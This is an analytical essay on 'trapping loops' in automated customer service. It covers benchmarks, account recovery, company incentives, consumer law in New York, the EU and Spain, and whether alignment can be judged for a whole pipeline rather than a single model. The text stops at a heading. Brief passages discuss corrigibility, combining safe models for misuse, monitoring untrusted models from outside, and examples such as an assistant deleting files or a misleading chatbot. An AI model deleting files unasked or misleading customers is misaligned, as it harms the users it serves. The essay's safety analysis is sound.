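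Benchmarks such as tau2-bench measure whether an agent can reach an outcome the designers chose, but not whether every customer has an outcome to reach. In tau2-bench, a transfer to a human ends the conversation, so an agent can get full marks for passing a customer to an employee who might have no power to help in a real company.

A test for traps would have to continue past that point. The tester could take away one thing at a time, such as the simulated customer's phone, mailbox or passport, and let the customer try every available route. The run would count as a success only if someone with authority decided the case. The simulated staff would need exactly the powers real staff have. The test would still miss any loss the tester hadn't thought of.

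### Limits that lead somewhere

The simplest remedy is a *bound*, a limit on repetition such as the hop counts that protect mail servers. Most frameworks for building AI agents offer one. OpenAI's Agents SDK, for example, stops with an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. Hou and colleagues point out that developers can leave such a limit out, set it so it has no effect, or attach it to the wrong part of the program.

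Even a well-placed limit helps a user only if reaching it leads to something useful. Volvo's time limits did this by raising the priority of cases that took too long. A low-impact case that nobody considered urgent had three weeks before this happened. But Volvo's measure of resolution time left out time spent waiting for the user. If the same clock governed the limit, a case could stay in the "waiting" status without gaining priority, and a user who couldn't reply would be stuck. A safer rule would let staff pause the clock only for a fixed time, and then require someone to contact the user in another way.

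### A history that travels with the case

A record that follows a customer from ticket to ticket can prevent repeated advice and stop each new ticket from resetting a limit, but only if people and programs act on it. Volvo's system recorded all 20 handovers of the case that took over a year. Analysts found the case through that record, but the two teams had kept passing it back and forth while the system recorded each handover. A rule could have sent the case to a manager in charge of both teams the second time it came back. Similarly, Hasan and BusiReddyGari found in *DPBench*, the experiment with philosophers and forks, that letting the players remember earlier steps had no detectable effect on how often they got stuck.

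A history can also spread a mistake. If a fraud classifier wrongly marks someone as a thief and every department sees the mark, each employee they deal with starts out suspicious. The record therefore needs to include the reason for a decision and a way to correct it.

### Getting in without the lost credential

The 2,000 locked-out customers needed a way to prove who they were without their old phone numbers. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recognises four ways to recover an account:

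- a recovery code that the user saved in advance, for example on paper;
- a code that the service sends to an address it has already checked;
- a code that reaches the user through a trusted contact, such as a relative;
- a repeat of the original identity check.

To get back into an account that normally requires two factors to log in, the user needs either two codes from different methods or one code and a login factor that still works. Otherwise, they must repeat the identity check. An owner who had kept a printed code and could still read their email would therefore get back in.

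This remedy fails when people never save the code or name a contact. It can also fail if two routes depend on the same thing, such as a phone that is later stolen. A company can look for these shared dependencies by repeating the diagram check with one item deleted at a time.

### Someone who can decide

Handing a case to a human is *escalation* only if that person has wider authority, which is different from expertise. Volvo's first-line teams passed 32% of their cases to second- or third-line specialists, who knew more about the products. Buttfield-Addison, whose Apple account was closed, spoke to a senior adviser who presumably knew a good deal about such cases but couldn't reopen the account.

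NIST's guidelines on redress call for support staff who can override automated outcomes, along with a complaints procedure that people can find and track. NIST wrote them mainly for US federal agencies, and private companies' legal duties to offer contact with a human are separate.

Another remedy is to give each case a named owner who stays responsible until the case reaches an exit, even if other people do the work. Volvo's log had a field called "owner", but it changed whenever someone else took over, so it showed only the current handler. Cases that returned to their first handler were quicker, but this is weak evidence that a lasting owner helps, because Kumar and Thummadi did not test the idea directly.

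A named owner is of little use if that person is away, has too many cases, or has no power over the department causing the problem. The Target customer knew that the manager could give him a refund, but not when the manager would be in the shop.

### Two remedies under test

Few researchers have tested remedies for loops in controlled experiments. In *DPBench*, three rounds of discussion cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's deadlock rate from 90% to zero. Five rounds left one deadlock in 20 games, so there was no sign that going beyond three rounds would help.

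Hasan and BusiReddyGari also reduced the deadlock rate to zero without discussion by changing the players' instructions. One version told even-numbered players to reach for the right fork first and odd-numbered players to reach for the left. Another told players to occasionally wait a turn or two before picking up a fork. Each version ran for only 20 games, so the true deadlock rate could still be as high as about 16%. The first instruction takes much less work than discussion, and two automated departments that need the same records could use a similar rule about which record to reserve first.

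The fixed procedure that Nakatsu and Wang tested in October 2026, which got their sales agents out of a compliance deadlock with a simulated executive in all five runs, has three steps:

1. A program detects the deadlock when the executive sends the forbidden link and the agents haven't repeated it.
2. It erases the agents' record of the conversation, while the executive's side keeps its own.
3. It sends a message that the researchers wrote beforehand.

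The procedure worked so well partly because the researchers had also written the executive's rules and worded the message to fit an exception in them. In five further runs, a language model wrote the message. A second model approved four of the five messages, but all five failed an automatic check for the required content, so the program sent the prepared message instead.

Designers can therefore prepare a way out that works well if they know that one exists and what it requires. Both experiments had a solution within the rules, unlike the locked accounts.

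### Impostors use the same routes

The strongest objection to these remedies is that any route that lets owners back in is also open to thieves who pretend to be owners. Thieves can pick the easiest route, so one weak route undoes the protection of all the others.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, suffered a cyberattack in August 2023. According to a lawsuit it filed in July 2025, the attacker phoned the help desk that the contractor Cognizant ran for it, and the staff handed over passwords and reset the second step of the login without checking who was calling. Clorox put the damage at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for limited help-desk work, not to manage its cybersecurity. If Clorox's account is right, the lack of identity checks made it easy for anyone who was locked out to regain access, but it also let the attacker in.

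The risk depends on how many impostors try a route as well as how often they fool the staff. Suppose the invented company lets customers without a phone ask for a human review. In one month, 2,000 owners and 20,000 thieves apply, and the staff readmit 95% of the owners, or 1,900. If the staff also accept 1% of the thieves, 200 accounts go to thieves. If they accept 10%, thieves get 2,000 accounts, which is more than the owners get back.

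A delay can reduce this harm. NIST's guidelines require a service to notify the account holder when someone recovers an account. If the company sent that notice and waited a week before unlocking the account, the real owner would have time to object. But the notice would have to go to several addresses, because a message to the old phone number would reach only the stranger who has it now.

Closing every recovery route would not make the accounts safe, because a stranger who now has an owner's old phone number can already get in.

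The objection also applies only to returning accounts. A refusal by an employee with authority is an exit too, and it gives a thief nothing. The main burden of such reviews is staff time. At 15 minutes each, 22,000 reviews would take 5,500 hours, or about 34 people working full time for the month.

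## Who gains from a loop, and who must answer for it?

Reviewing the locked-out customers' cases by hand would take about 34 full-time employees. The hypothetical company saves their salaries as long as it leaves the loop in place, so such loops may not be accidents.

Trapping loops may be accidental, because each team looks after its own component and nobody notices what the components do together. But a loop that starts by accident can last because it saves the company money. The remedy then changes, since a company that has made a mistake needs to find out about it, but if it profits from the mistake, it needs a reason to stop.

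### When giving up counts as success

Companies often measure a support bot by its *containment*, the share of conversations that never reach a paid employee. The consultant Brinsa (2026) criticizes this measure in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* because it counts a closed chat as a success whether the bot solved the problem or the customer gave up.

Suppose a bot handles 1,000 conversations, and the company then adds an easy way to reach an employee. (The numbers are invented.)

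| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The bot solves the problem | 700 | 700 |
| An employee solves the problem | 100 | 300 |
| The customer gives up | 200 | 0 |
| Containment | 90% | 70% |
| Problems solved | 80% | 100% |

Every customer gets help, and the company pays $1,600 more if each conversation with an employee costs $8. But a manager with a containment target of 85% would have to undo the change, even if nobody at the company wanted customers to give up. Containment for the 2,000 locked-out customers is 100%, because none of their conversations reaches an employee.

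This is only an incentive, and it doesn't show how many companies act on it.

### Sludge and administrative burden

The economist Richard Thaler helped popularise the word *sludge* for friction that makes it harder for people to do what is good for them. In *Nudge, Not Sludge* (2018), he describes a British newspaper that offered him a month's trial for £1. To cancel, he would have had to phone London during office hours and give 15 days' notice.

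Researchers who study government use the term *administrative burden* for the effort of learning about a service, the demands of complying with its rules, and the stress and stigma involved. Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan, who set out these three parts in their 2018 book of that name, argue that politicians sometimes create such burdens on purpose, because making a benefit hard to claim attracts less opposition than cutting it.

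*Who Is Screened Out?* (2019), by Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li, found that when the US Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits, applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of people receiving benefits fell by 16%. This counts against the common defence that hurdles put off people with weak claims. If the closures had mainly deterred people who didn't qualify, the number of recipients would have fallen by a smaller percentage than the number of applications. Either the extra trouble put off people who did qualify, or some of them applied without help and failed. Both could happen without anyone intending it.

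A company can profit from making compensation harder to get. In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu (2019) built a mathematical model of a company whose first-line staff can offer only limited compensation. Customers with larger claims have to go through the trouble of reaching someone more senior, and some decide it isn't worth it. In the model, under certain conditions, the company earns more this way than it would by letting the first person settle every claim. But companies also have ordinary reasons to limit what junior staff can approve.

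### The Amazon Prime case

The best-known allegation that a company deliberately made leaving difficult concerns Amazon Prime, a paid membership that includes fast delivery. In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over how people joined and left Prime. According to the FTC, cancelling online took four pages and six clicks, with fifteen options to consider. Amazon called the process "Iliad" internally, presumably after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. The FTC also alleged that Amazon's leaders had slowed or rejected changes to make cancelling easier because they would have cost the company money.

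Amazon disputed the allegations. In September 2025, a few days into the trial, it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

Customers who persisted could get out of Iliad, so it was not a trapping loop. Investigators could also find out what the company knew more easily than with the locked accounts. Amazon controlled every page, and its staff discussed what those pages did, which left documents for the FTC to find. If a loop arises between a fraud classifier, a chatbot and a ticket rule, there may be no such documents, because nobody discussed the combination. Their absence could mean that the company honestly didn't know about the loop, or that it preferred not to look.

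### The case for automated service

Most customers probably gain from automation. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) notes that AI now commonly handles routine requests faster and more cheaply than a call centre. In the locked-account example, 98,000 owners get back in within minutes. If an employee spent 15 minutes on each of the 100,000 cases instead, the work would take 25,000 hours a month, and most of those owners would wait longer.

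Fraud is the other main argument, because thieves can try any route that lets owners back in. A detailed explanation of a lock would also help the next thief, so companies have a reason not to give one.

These arguments justify starting with an automated check, but not closing a ticket that nobody with authority has read. It is harder to decide who should pay for someone to read it. At $30 an hour, the 22,000 reviews in the earlier example, most of them for thieves, would cost $165,000 a month, or about $83 for each of the 2,000 owners. An account might be worth less than that to the company but far more to its owner, who may have years of photographs in it. A company that considered only its own money could then rationally leave the owner locked out.

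### How to tell accident from profit

Purely accidental loops should be about as common in purchases as in refunds, but loops that persist because companies profit from them should be more common in refunds, cancellations and complaints. Finding more loops there wouldn't prove that anyone planned them, because a broken checkout page shows up in the sales figures within hours and a broken refund form doesn't. But it would show that companies first repair the faults that cost them money.

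It would also help to know how long a loop lasts after someone reports it, and whether companies fix loops when trapping people becomes more expensive. A company that simply didn't know about a loop should act soon after the first clear report, whatever the fines. If loops disappear only once a regulator starts fining companies for them, the money companies saved was probably part of the reason the loops lasted.

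The published cases don't settle the question. X's lockout of its own users looks like an accident, since X gained nothing from it and its engineers reportedly began reversing the change the same day. Target and Apple each had $100 to lose by refunding the customer they sent back and forth, but their staff seem mostly to have been following ordinary rules.

### New York City's proposed rule

In October 2026 New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) proposed a rule on automated customer service, a step towards making companies pay for such loops. The department's commissioner, Samuel Levine, led consumer protection at the FTC when it sued Amazon. Gold (2026), in *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, reports that the city could become the first place in the country to protect consumers from chatbot loops.

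The rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, including those based elsewhere. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) explains that the rule would cover any customer service system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. It would therefore apply to old telephone menus as well as new AI agents.

Businesses would have four main duties:

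- They must tell customers at the start that they are not dealing with a person. Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service* explains that failing to do so would be a deceptive trade practice.
- They must provide help in a "reasonable and timely manner".
- They must not promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem, or give them irrelevant or wrong answers.
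- They should offer a simple way to reach a person.

According to Brinsa, the last duty works through a *rebuttable presumption*. Normally the city would have to prove that a business had broken the rule. But if the business runs an automated system with no route to a person, the city may presume a violation, and the business must then disprove it. This matters because customers and officials see only the system's messages, while the business can examine the rules that produce them.

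The route itself should take a single step, such as pressing 0 or saying "agent", which puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can offer one of seven alternatives:

- the hours when staff are available
- a telephone number
- a live chat
- a contact form
- a number for text messages
- an email address
- a way to leave a message and request a call back, with a stated time for the reply

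A business with no staff free could apparently comply with the rule by giving an email address. That is weaker than some summaries suggest, including Gold's, which describes the rule as requiring businesses to connect people to a human quickly if the chatbot fails.

Even so, some customers would settle for an alternative. Brinsa quotes an anonymous public comment on the rule from a pharmacy customer who, when returning the pharmacy's calls, had to shout at an AI phone system for more than four minutes just to leave the information the staff had asked for. If there was a problem with the insurance or the dose, the customer had to go there in person or give up on the prescription. The customer would have been happy with voicemail instead of a direct line to an employee. But a pharmacy could comply with the rule by offering its opening hours instead.

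### Fines and enforcement

The proposed fines are $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each one after that. How much this would matter to a company depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 customers who get locked out each month live in New York. If the city counted each of them separately, the first month would cost

$525 + $1,050 + 48 × $3,500 = $169,575,

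which is slightly more than the $165,000 it would cost to review every case by hand. If the city counted the whole loop as one violation, the company would pay $525, and ignoring the rule would be much cheaper than obeying it.

*Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a briefing for businesses by the law firm WilmerHale, explains that besides fines, the DCWP can go to court for refunds and for orders to change a practice. It can also demand documents, which could include a company's containment targets. Those targets would help to show whether the company knew that customers were giving up.

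The department can already act against deception. Newsroom America's *NYC's "Click-to-Cancel" Rule Takes Effect as DCWP Unveils Complaint Portal* (2026) mentions that the department's lawsuit against CarGurus, a car-comparison site, includes a complaint about a misleading AI chatbot. But a loop can trap people without telling them anything false. City law also prohibits "unconscionable" practices, roughly those that take unfair advantage of people, but the department can't challenge such a practice until it has completed a rule about it. The mayor supports a bill, introduced on 12 November, that would let the department act faster. Another planned bill, the POWER Act, would let consumers sue for themselves.

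### Status and objections

The chatbot rule is not yet in force. The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December, so the wording may still change. Levine has said the start date depends on how many comments arrive and that companies will then get time to adapt.

If the chatbot rule takes about as long as the city's rule on cancelling subscriptions, it would start to apply some time in 2027. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Click to Cancel Rule* (2026), the department proposed the subscription rule on 8 April, held a hearing on 8 May and announced the final version on 10 July. The rule was in effect by late October.

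The city's evidence for the proposal includes research by Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy and by Protect Borrowers, an advocacy group.

Business groups have been fighting a separate package of AI bills in the City Council, and some of their objections would also apply here. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that broad definitions of terms such as "chatbot" could cover routine customer service software, which poses less risk than the most powerful AI systems. He also argues that businesses can't estimate the cost of complying with standards that nobody has defined yet.

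The first objection is weak for loops, because routine software is enough to create one, as in the locked-account example. The second is stronger, because a business that reads "repeatedly and unreasonably" can't tell whether sending a customer to the same menu three times would qualify, and the answer might depend on what the customer had asked.

### Would it free the locked-out customers?

A city inspector could check most of the rule by looking at the chatbot alone, because most of the duties apply to that one component. It must tell customers that it is a machine and offer something like "Press 0". This would get the locked-out customers into a queue for an employee, but that employee might have no more power to unlock an account than the chatbot. When staff were busy, the company could also offer its ticket form as the permitted alternative, and the ticket would still close after 14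 days.

The ban on repeated unhelpful menus is closer to a rule about the result, because it concerns what happens to one customer over several attempts. Each of the chatbot's transcripts looks fine on its own, so an inspector would have to follow a single customer to see the violation. The company could still argue that it acted reasonably, since the link works for 98% of owners. The success of that defence would probably depend on whether the customer had told the chatbot about the old phone number.

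### When an earlier score is the real decision

European law focuses on decisions rather than conversations. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is contract or consent, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

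It can be hard to say which part of a pipeline made a decision. The EU's Court of Justice faced this problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete data the applicant believed was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but not the details, and argued that it only supplied information while its clients made the decisions.

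In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to lend. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

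The ruling places a legal duty on a component because of what happens later in the pipeline. Two components with identical software could therefore have different duties if one bank treats the score as final and another treats it as one fact among many. A company that sells scores can't tell which rules apply to it without knowing how its customers use the scores.

This would help with some trapping loops. A fraud classifier that locks an account by itself is an easier case than SCHUFA, because nobody else is involved. The owner could ask for human intervention if losing the account was serious enough, as it might be for someone who ran a business from it. But Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, and the company could reply that it had decided nothing about the ticket and was waiting for the owner to confirm it. A court might reject that argument for the same reason SCHUFA's failed,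 because accepting it would leave the owner with nobody to hold responsible.

The ruling would be less useful to the customer who lost both her phone and her email. Neither company relied on a score or judgement from the other, so a court would find no earlier decision.

### Complaints that a machine cannot decide alone

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to guaranteeing an exit. Article 20 requires all but the smallest online platforms to let users complain for free if the platform removes their posts or suspends their account for illegal content or for breaking its terms. Users have at least six months to complain. The platform must send a reasoned decision on the complaint without undue delay and tell the user about independent bodies that can settle the dispute. Qualified staff must supervise these decisions, which may not be fully automated.

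Such a decision is an exit even if the answer is no, as with a British bank's "final response". The duty to decide applies however many components handled the complaint before it reached the staff. But the Act doesn't specify how closely staff must supervise, so one employee approving hundreds of automated answers an hour might arguably be enough.

The rule also covers only platforms such as social networks and online marketplaces, not banks or phone companies. It might not apply to a lock that a company described as protecting the owner from thieves rather than punishing the owner for breaking the terms. And if the complaint form required a login, a locked-out user couldn't use it, although the Act requires the complaint system to be easy to access.

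Article 12 of the same Act covers more companies but requires less of them. Online services that carry or store their users' information must provide a point of contact that does not rely solely on automated tools. A user can therefore get a message to a person, but the article doesn't require that person to decide anything.

### Other rights to reach a person

Spain passed a general customer service law in December 2025 and gave companies a year to adapt. It applies to large companies and to suppliers of basic services such as energy and telecoms. These companies may not rely on automated answering alone, and a customer who asks for a person on the phone should normally get one within three minutes. They must also answer complaints within 15 working days.

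EU rules on financial services sold at a distance, which apply from June 2026, include a narrower right. If a firm uses a tool such as a chatbot to explain a product, the consumer can ask to speak to a person before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. This right mainly protects people from buying something they don't understand, and is less useful to an existing customer who can't get into an account.

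From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses to try to connect customers stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call them back, PYMNTS reports. A proposed US federal law, the Keep Call Centers in America Act, would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with an automated system and offer a transfer, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026).

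Regulators can easily check time limits, but the California limit and Spain's three-minute limit cover only how soon a person answers. The customer with the stolen phone could reach an employee at each company within minutes, and both employees could correctly tell her that their company's procedure requires the other service. Spain's 15-day limit on complaints would help her more, because each company would have to give her an answer. Even if that answer were another refusal, she could then challenge it.

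## Can alignment be judged for a pipeline instead of a model?

Laws such as Spain's judge a company by what happens to its customers. AI developers mostly judge one model at a time, by whether it behaves as they intended. A chatbot can do well by that standard and still be part of a trapping loop.

### Alignment for one model

A model is *aligned* if it pursues the goals that the people responsible for it intend. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives an example of misalignment in which a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. OpenAI distinguishes this from an execution error, in which the assistant understands the task but makes a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine.

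Even a single model has to serve several parties. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user. If a developer tells a model that tutors maths not to give away answers and a pupil demands one, the model should follow the developer. Because the ranking determines whose instructions take priority, a tester can judge from the model's reply whether it was aligned.

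A pipeline has no such ranking. In the locked-account example, the fraud team wants to keep thieves out, the support manager wants no old tickets, and the owner wants the account back. The phone company that reassigned the owner's number has no aim for the account.

If a pipeline is aligned whenever all its components are, the locked-account pipeline would count as aligned, because its chatbot never gave a wrong answer. A loop that saves the company 34 salaries might also count as aligned if the test is whether the pipeline serves the company's goals.

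### A minimum that people can test

A more modest approach is to look for a condition that all the parties could accept without agreeing on a goal. One candidate is that every person can always reach an exit through actions open to them. The owner and a thief would both get a decision, and the thief's would be a refusal. The fraud team could accept this if the staff were good at telling the two apart.

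A company can test this condition by searching a diagram of its process or sending simulated customers through it, as long as the test accounts for things people may not have, such as a phone.

But the condition is weak. Suppose the company gave one employee the authority to decide tickets, and that employee refused every one. All 2,000 owners would reach an exit and could challenge the refusals, but every decision would be wrong. A pipeline could also meet the condition while making people wait two years, or while letting some people out in minutes and others only after months.

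These faults call for other kinds of evidence:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Can everyone reach an exit? | a search of the diagram, or simulated customers |
| Do they reach it soon enough? | the time from first contact to decision, counting people who gave up |
| Is the decision correct? | a second reviewer's verdict on a random sample of cases |
| Is it fair? | a comparison of how similar people fared |

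The condition also doesn't cover people who aren't making a request. A pipeline that promptly helped each customer defraud somebody else would meet it. The condition is a minimum requirement for avoiding one kind of failure, and falls well short of a definition of alignment.

### Does alignment carry over from the parts?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that combining aligned components doesn't guarantee an aligned system, and that the same is true of *corrigibility*, a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. The locked accounts illustrate both points. Each of the four teams can correct its own component, but none is responsible for correcting the trap that the components create together. Switching off the chatbot would only leave the account owners with one fewer way to seek help.

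Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about different harms. Bisconti and colleagues (2025) classify the risks that arise when models interact. Spera's theorem shows that two safe agents can together have a forbidden capability. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2025) found that people can misuse several models together even when each is safe by itself.

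Wentworth concedes that capable, aligned agents might coordinate. *DPBench* provides a little evidence for this, since copies of one model avoided deadlock after several rounds of discussion. A capable model handling the tickets might notice that a customer had opened six and ask the chatbot what was going on.

But agents can coordinate only if they can contact each other and have the authority to act on what they learn. The email provider and the phone company never contacted each other.

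### Two fair advertisers, one unfair result

Computer scientists have proved that fairness can also be lost when parts are combined. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, use a definition under which a program is fair if it treats similar people similarly. What counts as similar depends on the task, since two people can be equally qualified for a job but differ in how likely they are to buy a pram. Let *D*(*u*, *v*) be a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much two people differ for a given task, and let *p*ᵤ and *p*ᵥ be their chances of a positive result. The program is fair if, for every pair of people,

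|*p*ᵤ − *p*ᵥ| ≤ *D*(*u*, *v*).

Suppose an employer and a shop compete for the only advert slot on a web page. (The numbers are invented.) Ana and Bea are equally qualified for the job, so the employer bids for each of them with a probability of 0.5. Ana has just had a baby and is far more likely than Bea to buy household goods, so the shop bids for Ana with a probability of 0.8 and for Bea with a probability of 0.2. If their interest in household goods differs by at least 0.6, both advertisers are fair by the definition.

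The shop pays more, so it wins whenever both bid. Each woman sees the job advert only if the employer bids and the shop doesn't:

- Ana: (1 − 0.8) × 0.5 = 0.1
- Bea: (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4

Bea is four times as likely as Ana to see the job ad, although they are equally qualified. Testing either advertiser alone would not reveal a problem. Dwork and Ilvento prove that almost any two tasks can combine in this way, whatever rule decides who wins when both advertisers bid.

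The employer might notice that its advert reaches too few women and raise its bids for women in general. It would then reach more women like Bea, while the shop continued to outbid it for new mothers. The overall figure for women could look right while mothers still missed out. The employer may have no data on who has children, and the law may forbid it to collect any. The company with the locked accounts had a similar gap in its knowledge about phone numbers.

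The website can solve the problem without changing either advertiser. Before anyone bids, it picks one of the two at random and lets only that one compete. With a fair coin, each woman sees the job advert with a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But the page shows fewer adverts. Ana used to see one 90% of the time and now sees one 65% of the time.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge and repair whole pipelines, because the website's operator doesn't need to know how the advertisers choose their bids. But the operator must control the point where the advertisers meet, and nobody controlled the corresponding point between the email provider and the phone company.

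Dwork and Ilvento also show that the verdict depends on which outcome one measures. Suppose two students' qualifications give them a 10% and a 20% chance at any one college. If both apply to five such colleges and the decisions are independent, their chances of at least one place are 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% and 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. The gap grows from 10 percentage points to 26, even though each college's gap exactly matches the difference in qualifications. Because a place is of little use to a student who can't afford it, the relevant outcome may be whether at least one college offers both a place and enough financial aid. Similarly, the relevant outcome for a locked-out owner is getting a decision rather than opening a ticket.

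They conclude that tests of the parts alone can't show that a system is fair. Such tests also can't show that it is unfair, because parts that look unfair can combine into a fair whole.

### Safe AI or safe use of AI?

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) conclude in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* that developers should put much less effort into the model. They contrast "safe AI", a model that people can trust, with "safe use of AI", a system that stays safe even though nobody can fully trust the model inside it. They consider aligning opaque models intractable. Nobody knows exactly how such a model works, and they argue that training can't remove all its defects because it has a huge number of them and each rarely shows up.

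Bloomfield and Rushby's alternative is to treat the model as an untrusted part and check it from outside, as engineers do with the AI in a self-driving car. The check may use conventional software or a different AI. Because a deployed system has a specific purpose, engineers can list the harms it could do and work out how reliable it needs to be, which is much harder for a general-purpose model. Bloomfield and Rushby want each deployed system to have an *assurance case*, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system has the properties it needs.

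"Intractable" may be too strong. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company's newer models follow its rules better than older ones did, and attributes this mostly to real improvements in alignment. But Bloomfield and Rushby can accept that models are improving and still insist on an outside check, because better behaviour on average doesn't guarantee good behaviour in every case.

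An outside check would also have to follow the whole case, because each of the chatbot's replies to a locked-out owner is correct by itself. It could flag a case when the same person comes back a third time with the account still locked.

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a related argument about misuse. An email that lures someone to a fraudulent website can look exactly like an ordinary work email. The harmful part is the website, which the model has no access to. A model could refuse to write such emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse placed outside the model, for example in the software that scans incoming mail.

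The chatbot in the locked-account example also lacks context, because it can't see that the customer's number now belongs to a stranger. But a stuck customer, unlike a fraudster with a reason to hide the context, will gladly explain it, so a model that uses her explanation can fill in part of what is missing. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument is weaker outside misuse. The customer can't supply all of the missing context, though, since she doesn't know how the ticket rule works.

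They also suggest that people keep treating safety as a property of models because it would be convenient if it were one. A developer could test a model, release it, and accept liability only if the model broke its guarantees. When safety depends on the model's surroundings, it is much harder to say who is responsible, as in the SCHUFA case.

*The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay from the Collective Intelligence Project, adds that a well-behaved model can make the whole system more dangerous, because developers who trust it may leave out other safeguards. The essay compares the model to a bank teller who follows every rule while unknowingly processing a fraud. The bank can still catch the fraud because its alarms for unusual transactions don't depend on the teller. The essay offers no data on how often developers become complacent, but the comparison does suggest a gap in customer service, since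 the company in the example has no alarm for customers who keep coming back.

### Why test the parts at all?

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a May 2024 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used, and they say that aligning models is not useless.

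Trapping loops are a further reason to keep testing the parts, because sometimes a part is broken. For example, a thorough test of X's re-enrolment page alone could have revealed its fault.

Testing a whole pipeline also relies on facts about its parts. A diagram may show a route from the identity check to "back in", but the route fails if the check rejects correct codes. A developer can also fix a fault in a widely used model once, for every pipeline that uses it. Otherwise, each company running one of those pipelines would have to find the fault and work around it.

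### Combining the evidence

If tests of the parts and of the whole both matter, someone has to combine the results. Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to do this automatically. Each test result becomes a record with six entries: the property tested, a plain description, the method of measurement, the value, the evidence, and the conditions under which the result holds. The evidence includes a digital fingerprint of the exact file tested, so nobody can mistake an old result for one from a new version.

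Zhao's main example is a chatbot that searches a collection of documents and bases its answers on what it finds. The collection has 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 0.95. The developers add 2,000 documents from a less reliable source, with a score of 0.80. A *propagation* rule works out the new score from the old ones, here as an average weighted by the number of documents:

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92.

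*Dependency* rules state which results rely on others. The system counts as truthful only if the documents and the search tool have passed their tests, and the search tool's score is valid only if its training finished properly. *Aggregation* rules combine the scores of parts that work side by side. If two models vote on an answer and their scores for resisting attacks are 0.8 and 0.6, a cautious rule gives the pair the lower score.

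The records stay in use after release. In the example, a monitoring program samples the chatbot's answers and finds that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The company's policy requires an alert at 3% and a return to the previous version above 4%, so the system does both without waiting for anyone to write a report.

This would be an improvement on test results scattered across teams, but the combined numbers can mislead. The average of 0.92 is right for the documents as a whole, but users don't ask about documents at random. If this week's questions all concern the new ones, the relevant figure is 0.80. Taking the lower score isn't always cautious either. Suppose each score is the share of attacks that a model withstands, and the pair withstands an attack only if both models do. If one model fails on 20% of attacks and the other fails on a different 40%, the pair fails on 60%, so its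 score is 0.4 rather than the lower model's 0.6.

The same difficulty arises with people. Suppose the identity check works for 98% of locked-out owners, and the company opens a passport counter that would work for 95% of them. Together the two routes might work for everyone, or the total might stay at 98% because the owners without the phone are all among those who can't get to the counter. The percentages alone don't show which is true, because they leave out which people each route works for.

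A record could instead say "owners who still have the phone on file" or "owners with a passport who can travel to the counter". Such records are simple to combine, because a person is stuck only if none of the descriptions fits them. Zhao gives no rule for following a person through a system, but the entry for conditions could hold this information.

The method would already expose some traps because it does not allow circular dependencies. For example, an engineer could not enter the promises of the email provider and the phone company, because each depends on the other.

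So far the method has only a prototype and this one worked case, which Zhao presents as an illustration. For properties that are hard to measure, such as whether an answer reflects good values, Zhao suggests requiring a signed review by an expert. A company could handle refusals the same way, keeping each case open until a named employee signs the decision.

### What a model can tell a stuck user

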